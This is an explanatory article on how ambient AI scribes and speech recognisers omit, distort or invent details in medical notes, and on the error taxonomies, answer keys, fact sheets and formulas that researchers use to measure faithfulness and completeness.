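# Measuring omissions and invented details in AI summaries of medical, legal and meeting conversations

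## How a recorded conversation becomes a signed record

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation through a phone or computer microphone and drafts a structured clinical note. The doctor and patient talk as usual, and the draft appears on the screen soon after they finish. The doctor then reads it, corrects it and signs it into the patient's file. Similar software now drafts police reports, summaries of asylum interviews and meeting minutes, but researchers have studied the medical tools most closely.

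Those tools have spread quickly. In a 2025 national survey analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), 73% of US hospitals reported using AI to document consultations, more than reported any other use of AI. A hospital where a few doctors have a scribe counts the same in that figure as one where everybody does. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a wider category than scribes, up from 21% in 2024. In the UK, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who answered an August 2025 survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, were using a scribe and another 39% meant to start soon. NHS England has since urged health organisations to use a new self-certified registry of 19 suppliers, in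 *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that scribe use in Spanish outpatient clinics rose from 2.7% of consultations to about 31% in the sixteen months to December 2025.

A conversation becomes a signed record in four stages. A microphone captures the conversation as a recording, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the transcript into an unchecked draft. A person then edits and approves the draft, which makes it the signed record. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that each stage works only from the output of the one before. The language model has no access to the conversation itself, so an error in the recording or the transcript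 can pass into the draft.

### The recording and the transcript

A microphone captures only what people say aloud. If the doctor looks at a rash without describing it, or the patient answers with a nod, the later stages have no record of it. Speech can also be too unclear on the recording to make out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the doctor asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe's note nevertheless listed a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might wrongly withhold it.

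The aspirin allergy is an invented detail, a statement with no basis in the conversation. Many sources call this a hallucination, and some call it a fabrication or confabulation. Fox and colleagues judged only the finished note, so it is unclear which stage produced the error. The speech recogniser may have put a word into the gap, or the language model may have completed the allergy line by itself.

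A speech recogniser can mishear because it picks the words that best fit both the sound and the patterns of language it learned in training, and more than one sequence often fits. *For the record*, a review of these tools for dentists by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), describes an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one system transcribed as at least ten minutes. The review gives this as an example of hallucination, but the instruction was real and only the duration changed, so it is a distortion, meaning something that was said but recorded wrongly. A drug name can also change, as in one note that Fox and colleagues checked, where Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Recognisers also omit or mistranscribe short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's yes or no.

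Speech recognisers sometimes write whole sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave it 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, from interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder often caused by stroke) and with a comparison group. They ran the clips twice, in April and May 2023, because they expected invented text to differ between runs and real speech to come out much the same. They then checked the suspicious clips by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a line about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added something about egg wash.

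In all, 187 clips (1.4%) produced invented text in at least one run. Of the transcriptions with inventions, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method could not detect an invention that was identical in both runs.

Pauses made invented text more likely. People with aphasia pause for longer, and invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of their clips, compared with 1.2% for the comparison group. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the part of Whisper that writes the text is itself a language model, guided by the sound. When the sound carries little information, it guides the model less, and the model continues with whatever text is likely because its training rewarded fluent text. Whisper's large-v3 version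 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of empty-room noise.

By December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran those clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and they thought the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the 187 clips were the ones on which Whisper had failed, so the test could not show how often the other systems failed on different clips.

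Newer results suggest the problem is general. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to clips from company earnings calls and mark the invented text in the output of seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. All seven invented text on real speech, in between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Much of the invented text was trivial. On average, each model's ten most common invented phrases, typically "thank you" or "okay", made up 55% of its invented text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, the newer systems Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR produced text for 25% to 29% of noise files for which the correct output was no text.

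Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, a Malay version of Whisper produced text for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it transcribed only 41.1% of the short phrases that were in the audio, compared with 69.8% for the unmodified model. Zolkepli's own retraining, which used both silence and audio containing the commonly invented phrases, improved the figures to 2.4% and 82.7%. None of these researchers tested a commercial scribe, so the rate of invented text in clinical transcripts could be well below or above these figures.

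### The draft

A transcript should contain every word, and the language model has to select the parts that matter for the note. In another consultation from Fox and colleagues, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The draft included the advice that followed from this diagnosis but left out the diagnosis itself. This scribe had received a written transcript instead of audio, so mishearing cannot explain the omission.

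An omission is something that the conversation established and the record needed, but that the text leaves out. Missing small talk doesn't count, since a good note leaves out most of what people say. Drafting can also distort what was said. In one case, the patient still had to book a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in clinic that day.

A draft is faithful to the degree that the conversation supports its contents, and complete to the degree that it includes what the conversation established and the record needs. A draft can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, a note with a single correct sentence would be completely faithful but nearly useless, because it would leave out most of what the record needs.

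### When an interpreter makes the first mistake

Both definitions require a single conversation to compare the note with, but when an interpreter is involved, the patient and the doctor may hear different things. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five scenarios between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, and scripted 20 interpreter errors across them. Medical students acted out the scenes. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes, one with explicit Spanish support (vendor A) and one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o (vendor B). The recordings included both the original statements and the interpreter's versions.

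| Interpreter errors | Number planted | Carried into vendor A's notes | Carried into vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In the patient's or caregiver's words | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| In the clinician's words | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Most errors in interpreting what patients said carried over into the AI notes. One patient said that he did not hear well and had ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. Vendor A's note then stated that there were "no other hearing problems", which turned the interpreter's omission into a false denial. Sometimes a note included details from the original Spanish that the interpreter had left out. When the interpreter failed to mention a child's wheezing, vendor A's note included it but vendor B's did not.

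Some of the interpreting errors that stayed out of the notes are also troubling. A clinician told a patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes had every six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that did not carry over into the notes. The notes match the clinician's words, but a later reader could not tell from them that the patient had heard a different dose schedule.

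In another scene the interpreter dropped "black stools" from a question, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having them, although nobody had asked the patient about them in Spanish. The researchers counted such unsupported denials as carried-over errors. If they had not, the totals would fall to 45% and 55%. All of these percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 scripted errors. The researchers saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the Spanish was never transcribed or the language model left it out.

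### The signature

In the last stage, the doctor reviews the chest-pain note on a screen and signs it. The line about aspirin looks like every other line, so a doctor who reads the plan closely but skips the history will sign the note without noticing it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kuhn argues that fluent drafts may encourage it, since a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it can discourage the scrutiny it needs. Omissions are even harder to spot, because the reader has to remember what should have been there. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) says in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which would leave the doctor with only memory to check the draft against. Users do know that drafts contain mistakes. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*,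 32% reported errors often or always, though most described them as minor.

Any error the doctor misses before signing the note becomes part of the patient's record. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested produced physical-examination findings for telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash. The next clinician to read the note would assume a colleague had seen the rash, and might use the description to judge whether the rash had changed. Records are also used for billing and in legal disputes. GAO lists patient harm and wrong payments among the possible results of inaccurate notes.

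All these systems rely on the signature as their safeguard. Kuhn notes that clinicians remain responsible for what they sign, whoever or whatever drafted it, and official rules generally assume the same. A police officer who approves a drafted report or a clerk who approves drafted minutes has the same responsibility. How well the safeguard works depends on how many errors the draft contains and how many of them the signer catches. A low error rate in drafts is no evidence of how many errors the signer catches.

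## What counts as an error, and how error rates are calculated

Auditors have to define an error before they can count the errors in a draft. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) proposed four classes of error: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) applied the same classes to drafts from two commercial AI scribes. Medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to the scribes and marked the errors in the drafts.

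| Class | Biro's definition, in short | Example from the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | The ear examination doesn't say which ear |
| Addition | The note adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | A medicine "to help with flare ups", when the patient had mentioned no recent flare-ups |
| Wrong output | The information is incorrect | The note links the contrast to the wrong test |
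| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The information is correct but doesn't suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |

Most additions are invented details, and most wrong outputs are distortions. But Biro's definition also allows an addition to be true but irrelevant, in which case it could also go in the last class. Two reviewers classified each error separately and then discussed their disagreements.

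Other studies divide errors differently. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors label any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination. A reversed denial is therefore a hallucination in their study, but would be a wrong output in Biro's. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) used the word more narrowly in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They asked physicians to separate hallucinations, which nobody had discussed, from "accidental inclusions", real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included.

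A single study can also classify similar mistakes differently. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) included a pneumonia case in which the doctor recommended hospital admission. The study counted a missing recommendation as an omission, but a statement that the decision would come later as an incorrect fact. Either way, the reader doesn't learn that the patient needed to be in hospital.

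### Mechanisms beneath the four classes

A label such as "wrong output" gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Fox and colleagues therefore divided the classes into thirteen mechanisms. These examples come from the notes they checked:

| Mechanism | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed denial | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness | The patient denied swelling and redness |
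| Plan written as done | The doctor discussed a choice between two antibiotics | Prescriptions issued for both |
| History written as examination | The patient had taken their own temperature at home, 37°C | 13.7°C, listed as a measurement from the visit |
| Wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had breast cancer |
| Retracted statement recorded as final | The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then switched to a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

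Most of these errors contain something that somebody said. A checker who only looked for each term in the transcript would find the breast cancer, the two antibiotics and the splint, and might mark all three as correct. The checker also has to establish who made each statement, whom it was about, and whether the event described had happened yet. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues found one note that attributed the doctor's comment about a side effect to the patient, and another that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

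Fox and colleagues could not fit the splint into any of their categories. The doctor mentioned it, so the scribe didn't invent it, and the scribe didn't reverse a denial. All 11 of their findings of this kind came from one consultation and probably represent two distinct errors, so they show that scribes can make this mistake but not how often.

The researchers searched every note twelve times, and several searches could find the same mistake, so eleven findings can amount to two errors. They confirmed 618 findings in total. A language model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which gave about 265 distinct errors. Grouping the findings by similarity of description gave between 352 and 529 errors.

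It can be unclear whether a mistake counts as one error or two, so the same note can have different error totals. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. An auditor could count this as one error (a distortion) or two (an omission and an invented detail).

### Deliberate omissions, inferences and misplaced facts

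A good note should omit some of what was said, so an auditor needs a standard for what belonged in it before counting omissions. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft lacked anything they would have included themselves. Asgari and colleagues had doctors mark each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used lists of key elements that two clinical experts had written in advance. A list applies the same standard to every note, but a physician using their own judgment can consider what the particular patient needed.

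The longer the list of facts a note is checked against, the more likely omissions become. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a language model listed the facts in each transcript. Even after its lists were cut to the core facts, they averaged about 25 to 33 items, depending on the source of the consultations, compared with 24 for lists written by people. The researchers acknowledge that the model's lists include more than a clinician would normally write down. Their test measures whether facts from the conversation appear in the note, so an adequate note could score badly.

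Inference causes the opposite problem, because a note may need to include things that nobody said. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with burning stomach pain after meals who takes ibuprofen almost every day. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI's note includes "peptic ulcer disease".

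The researchers, who work for a company that sells clinical documentation software, sort such statements into five tiers:

1. The conversation states it directly.
2. It is a paraphrase, or another name for the same drug.
3. It is a reasonable medical inference.
4. It is speculation with no basis in the conversation.
5. It contradicts the conversation.

They count the first three as supported and the last two as hallucinations. They argue that penalizing inference would push developers towards notes that match the transcript but leave out necessary clinical reasoning. Accepting inferences cut their measured hallucination rate by about three quarters.

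The argument is convincing for paraphrases. A judge that rejects "lisinopril" because the patient said "Zestril", a brand of the same drug, is wrong. The argument is weaker for diagnoses and plans. Vachhani and colleagues accept a line about considering a specialist referral if symptoms persist, because guidelines recommend it, even though the doctor never mentioned a referral. The referral may be good medicine, but another clinician reading the note would believe that this doctor had planned it. Vachhani and colleagues also accept a statement that ibuprofen caused the ulcer. Asgari and colleagues would probably count that as a hallucination, since one of their subtypes is a cause that the transcript doesn't explicitly support.

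Some inferences look like paraphrases but add information. The same example note records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. Nobody asked him how much he smoked.

*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a 2026 study of patient histories taken by AI, has a separate class for interpretations that are stronger than the available information supports. "Peptic ulcer disease" would fit this class because it presents a suspicion as a finding. "Possible peptic ulcer" would be a fair reading of what the doctor did.

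Whether an addition is an error also depends on what the document is for. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (2026) argues that counting every addition as an error makes no sense for documents that explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients, because patients need explanations that the source doesn't contain.

A fact can also appear under the wrong heading. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the account of the patient's illness but leaves the allergy section empty. Fox and colleagues accept a fact as recorded if it appears anywhere in the note, so they would not count this as an omission. Some other schemes would, because they require the fact to be in a particular section. The stricter rule measures whether a hurried reader would find the fact, not just whether the note contains it.

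The difference affects many facts because notes repeat information. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used for their test of omissions, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The heading a fact appears under can also change its meaning. For example, a temperature taken at home becomes false when it is moved from the patient's history to the doctor's measurements, so an auditor should treat that move as a distortion.

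### Grading severity

The class of an error is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A missing detail might be a vitamin supplement or a drug allergy. Severity scales therefore rate an error by what could happen if it stayed in the record.

Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Fox and colleagues use three grades. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. Anderson and colleagues adapted a harm scale from a US government health agency. The scale runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means a risk of death. In the only error they scored 4, the doctor had planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start an antibiotic, but the note said admission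 would be considered and antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection.

These grades assume that nobody corrects the error, so they don't reflect how easy it is to spot. An absurd dose that any doctor would notice can get the same grade as a plausible one that most would miss. Asgari and colleagues combine the harm with a likelihood, following the practice for medical devices, but only the likelihood that the scribe makes the error. Their harm levels also depend on the number of patients affected, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic".

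People grade errors differently unless they have written definitions. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate errors in their own notes from 0 to 5, using clinical judgment. A false statement that a patient was on methadone got a 3, and one that a patient had diabetes got a 4. The published counts combine errors rated 0 with notes that had no errors, so those errors don't show up in the results. One of them was an invented detail, advice on substance abuse that the doctor had never given.

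Fox and colleagues compared agreement between graders with and without a written rubric. Without a rubric, two language models grading the same details reached a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and different facts. Two clinicians later graded separate samples of errors. Their grades matched the rubric-based grades in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

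### The formulas and a worked example

Measuring both faithfulness and completeness requires two lists, one of the statements in the note and one of the facts that were established in the conversation and needed to be in the record.

**Faithfulness** = supported statements ÷ all statements in the note

**Completeness** = captured facts ÷ all facts on the list

Suppose a consultation about a chest infection establishes 20 facts, 5 of them critical. The draft note contains 18 statements, 16 of them supported. Two of the supported statements give the same fact, so the 16 capture 15 facts. Another statement gives the wrong dose of the antibiotic, which is a distortion, and the last describes a chest examination that never took place, which is an invented detail. The note omits the remaining 4 facts.

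| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 16 ÷ 18 | 89% |
| Wrong statements | 2 ÷ 18 | 11% |
| Completeness | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
| Omitted facts | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Errors per note | 6 ÷ 1 | 6 |
| Notes with at least one error | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

Completeness and omitted facts add up to 95% because the note neither captured nor omitted the antibiotic dose. It got the dose wrong.

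None of these figures shows whether the note lost the critical facts or the minor ones. A severity-weighted version gives each fact a weight:

**Weighted completeness** = total weight of captured facts ÷ total weight of all facts

If each critical fact has a weight of 3 and each other fact a weight of 1, the total is 5 × 3 + 15 × 1 = 30. Suppose the distorted dose and one of the omissions, a penicillin allergy, are both critical. The note then loses 6 points for those two and 3 for the other three omissions, which leaves 21 ÷ 30, or 70%. If all five lost facts had been minor, the result would be 83%, and if all five had been critical, it would be 50%. Unweighted completeness would be 75% in all three cases.

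The weight of 3 is arbitrary, so it helps to also report the number of critical facts lost, here 2 out of 5. Weighted completeness doesn't count the invented chest examination, which isn't on the list of facts, so it can't replace a measure of faithfulness.

Published severity scores are calculated a little differently. Anderson and colleagues add up the harm scores of all the errors and divide by the number of key elements, for a result from 0 (no errors) to 4. In a case with 20 elements, one potentially fatal error adds 0.2 to the score, the same as four errors with a harm score of 1. Taylor and colleagues give each note separate scores for omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias. Each score is 1 − 0.2 × severity, and the four add up to a total where 4 is best. A note whose only error is an omission of the highest severity still gets 3 out of 4. A good average on either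 scale therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous error.

### Why rates with different denominators can't be compared

All the percentages in the worked example are correct, so a vendor could advertise that only 11% of statements are wrong while a critic replies that 100% of notes contain errors. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the scribe deleted its two wrong statements, faithfulness would rise to 100%. But the antibiotic dose would now be missing, so the share of facts omitted would rise to 25%, and omissions would make up all the remaining errors. If the scribe instead added ten true but trivial statements, the share of wrong statements would fall from 11% to 7%, even though no error had been corrected.

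Error rates from a single study can also have different denominators, which makes the percentages misleading to compare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in the notes (191 of 12,999) and omissions in 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts (1,712 of 49,590). Across the study's 450 notes, that is about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. Omissions were therefore about nine times as common, although their percentage was only a little over twice as high.

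The denominator also matters when comparing severity in that study. The doctors rated 44% of hallucinations as major but 17% of omissions, and the researchers concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true per error, but there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in total, so a typical note was more likely to have a major omission than a major hallucination.

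A rate per sentence can't be converted into a rate per note without knowing how the errors are spread across notes. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences were in a different note, 42% of the notes would contain one. If they filled whole notes of average length, they would affect about seven notes, or less than 2%.

Error rates per note and per visit can also differ. Hose and colleagues reported 66 scribe errors across 11 patient visits, or six per visit. Biro reported 66 errors for one scribe across 22 notes, or three per note. These are probably the same 66 errors, because the research teams overlap and both reported that 83% of errors were omissions. Two residents read the script for each visit to the scribe, so each visit produced two notes.

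Fox and colleagues therefore never put rates per note, per sentence, per element and per case side by side. A share of errors, such as the 67% in the worked example, also depends on which classes of error the auditors looked for. If they had also checked for misplaced text and found three instances, omissions would have fallen to 4 out of 9 errors, or 44%, even though the scribe had omitted the same facts. Fox and colleagues list stigmatising language as "not measured" instead of zero because none of their targeted searches covered it.

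## What the draft is compared with

To identify missing or invented details, an auditor compares the draft with an answer key, a source treated as the truth about the consultation. The key can be the clinician's note, a transcript, the audio, a script with known facts, or the memory of the clinician who was there. All five have errors or gaps. If the key lacks a symptom that the patient mentioned, the auditor will count the symptom as invented if the scribe recorded it, and won't notice the omission if the scribe left it out.

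### The clinician's own note

Some research datasets pair each consultation with a clinician's note, called a reference note, which makes it easy to score an AI's note against a human one. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) used 207 reference notes to test automated checklists for AI notes. But clinicians' notes often don't match their consultations. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the clinicians' notes. It found that 31 notes accurately reflected the transcript on issues the patient raised, but only 21 did on issues the clinician raised.

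Notes also contain things that didn't happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 consultations. The observers could corroborate only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the notes listed as discussed, and 53.2% of the body systems listed as examined. Notes also omit some kinds of information more often than others. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of medical records with audio recordings, in which the records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of advice on stopping smoking.

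Two public collections of consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, include reference notes. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) released 57 mock primary-care consultations with audio, manual transcripts and notes. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) explains that five doctors from the UK company Babylon Health saw Babylon employees, who played patients from written case cards. After each consultation, the doctor wrote the note.

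*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) adapts 207 role-played US medical visits that a company had created for marketing demonstrations. Software drafted the notes and medical experts rewrote them. To make the demonstrations realistic, the creators had added details to the notes that had no basis in the conversation, such as blood pressure readings. Yim and colleagues removed most of these details but kept some, including patients' names and ages, where deleting them would have damaged the note.

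In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues had a language model compare each usable reference note with its transcript. They told it not to penalise valid paraphrases, and to call a discrepancy material if it could change a reader's understanding of the patient or the patient's care. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
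|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Missing facts, all notes | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong facts | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statements | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertain statements recorded as definite | 57 | 36 |

In one case of the last kind, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note listed the contusion as a definite diagnosis.

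The finding that every note was faulty depends on a strict standard applied by a single model. PriMock57's notes are also short by design, which inflates the number of missing facts. Even without the missing facts, about five material discrepancies per note remain in PriMock57 and about three in ACI-Bench. A physician checked eight of the corrections and agreed that each fixed a real defect, but the sample is small and the physician was one of the researchers. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools and would benefit commercially if the free answer keys were unreliable. However, they published the evidence for every discrepancy, so others can check the count.

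### Transcripts, recordings, scripts and memory

A transcript should include everything that anyone said, so it doesn't depend on what one doctor thought worth writing down. But the speech recogniser can mishear words. In ACI-Bench, a recogniser turned "hydronephrosis", a swelling of the kidney, into "high flow nephrosis". The reference note had the right word, so an auditor who trusted the transcript would have marked a correct note as wrong. It is harder to notice when a wrong note passes, which happens if the auditor checks it against the scribe's own transcript and both contain the same misheard drug name.

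An audio recording can settle what somebody said, but the GAO notes that some tools may not keep recordings. Listeners also have to pick out the facts from a recording themselves, and they pick different ones. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), clinicians listened to mock consultations, corrected five notes for each, and counted the errors. Their agreement on the number of omissions was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Audio also doesn't capture what the doctor saw. In interviews for *PhenoPad*, a study of a note-taking tool, four of five physicians thought audio and video would be useful additions to the note, especially for reflexes, movement disorders and facial expressions.

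In a scripted encounter, researchers decide the facts in advance. Kernberg and colleagues used 14 simulated visits, for which experts had written storyboards and trained actors to follow them. Two clinical experts then listed the key facts using both the storyboards and the transcripts. The transcripts matter because actors and doctors depart from their scripts. If the doctor never asks about a symptom on the actor's card and the actor never mentions it, its absence from the note isn't an omission. Fox and colleagues had this problem with PriMock57, because each file began with the complaint from the actor's case card. They removed that line after it contributed to the failure of five answer keys.

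The clinician's memory covers things no recording contains, such as the look of a rash. Taylor and colleagues relied on it when they asked physicians to judge 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The method is quick and works on real visits. However, an omission can go unnoticed if the physician has also forgotten the detail, and nobody else can check what the physician remembers.

### Building a fact sheet

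A fact sheet is an answer key that lists the separate facts established in a conversation. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) made an early version by hand in *Consultation Checklists*. A clinician listened to the recording and listed every fact, even medically irrelevant ones, so that the list wouldn't reflect one person's view of what belongs in a note. Listing the facts from a ten-minute consultation took about an hour and produced 56 items on average.

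Two clinicians made separate lists for the same ten consultations. About 94% of the first clinician's items were on the second's list, but only 78% of the second's were on the first's, because the second tended to add more detail. Clinicians judged notes much more consistently with the lists. Three who used them reached an agreement of 0.97 on the number of omissions, compared with 0.37 from audio alone, although the two studies used different consultations. When the three later listened to the recordings, they changed 3.9% of their verdicts on the notes' statements. Most changes were from incorrect to correct, which can happen when the list lacks a detail that the patient mentioned.

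Fox and colleagues had a language model list the facts in the transcript. They didn't give it a note, because a list influenced by a note could share that note's omissions. The model wrote one fact per item and supported each with a short quotation. If the patient was vague, the fact had to stay vague. The model also listed false statements a scribe might plausibly make and moments in the conversation a scribe could easily get wrong.

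Three separate model calls then criticise the sheet:

- A support critic checks that the transcript backs up every item.
- A materiality critic looks for trivia on the list and for important facts missing from it.
- A leakage critic looks for anything that could not have come from the transcript.

If they find a serious problem, the model gets one chance to revise the sheet, and the researchers discard it if the problem remains. At first they discarded 19 of the 57 PriMock57 sheets, partly because the model had turned garbled speech into confident statements of fact. Improving the instructions and removing the case-card line reduced the number to 11. A rule that let them delete a disputed false statement instead of the whole sheet then reduced it to 4.

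The remaining sheets were long. For consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, the model listed 42 required facts on average. A further step therefore separates core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient, from contextual ones. Counting only core facts cut the average for those consultations to 33, still more than on the human authors' lists.

Finally, two models from different companies use the written rubric to grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. If the models disagree, the fact gets the lower grade.

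### How far to trust the sheet

To test the extraction, Fox and colleagues compared the model's sheets with the human authors' lists for 27 of their own consultations. The model had found 646 of the 650 listed facts, or 99.4%. The comparison left out three consultations whose sheets had failed the critics, and the transcripts were written for the study, so they are cleaner than real speech. Across all 30 consultations, the model also found 13 core facts that the human authors had missed, mostly safety advice and symptoms that the patient had denied.

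Grading importance is less reliable. Without a rubric, two models agreed on 66% of 171 details, which sounds respectable. But graders who give most details the same grade will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the details, so kappa was only 0.177, compared with 0.662 under the written rubric.

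Those figures may overstate the improvement. The first pair of graders were successive versions of one company's model, while the second pair came from different companies and graded 683 details. Under the rubric, a test closer to the original design gave a kappa of between 0.50 and 0.56, so a large improvement probably remains. Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, and 14 of the physician's grades matched theirs. Of the seven facts that the models had graded as critical, the physician agreed on three and graded the other four as supporting.

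No independent clinician has checked whether doctors would call it an omission when a note leaves out a fact on these sheets. Until one does, the sheets are better evidence of what was said in the conversation than of what the note needed to include.

### Why it is hard to remove a fact

Testing whether a checker detects omissions requires notes that are certainly missing a known fact. Fox and colleagues used the fact sheets to repair the reference notes, then made copies with one fact removed. Removing a fact completely was difficult because the notes repeated 32% of their facts, and 52% of the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong.

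They tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, and only 71 of the edited notes passed verification by a panel of models. Of the 55 that failed, 29 still contained some trace of the fact, 28 no longer read naturally, and 18 had lost other information as well (some failed in several ways). In an earlier attempt, the deleted finding still appeared in the doctor's impression as "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today". Some of the failures came from the choice of targets, because those that combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, were especially hard to remove cleanly.

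The researchers therefore also made partial omissions, in which they deleted the main statement of a fact but left another mention of it. In 61 cases a full restatement survived, and in 55 of those it was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might miss it. Of the 293 omissions in the final test set, 150 are complete and 143 are partial. LLM judges did worst on the partial omissions that left a full restatement.

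### Simulated and live conversations

All of this material is simulated, mainly because real consultations are hard to obtain. Yim and colleagues point out that clinics don't routinely record visits and can't easily share the recordings without compromising patients' privacy. The largest collection they found had about 802,000 real conversations with notes, but it belonged to a company and was closed to other researchers.

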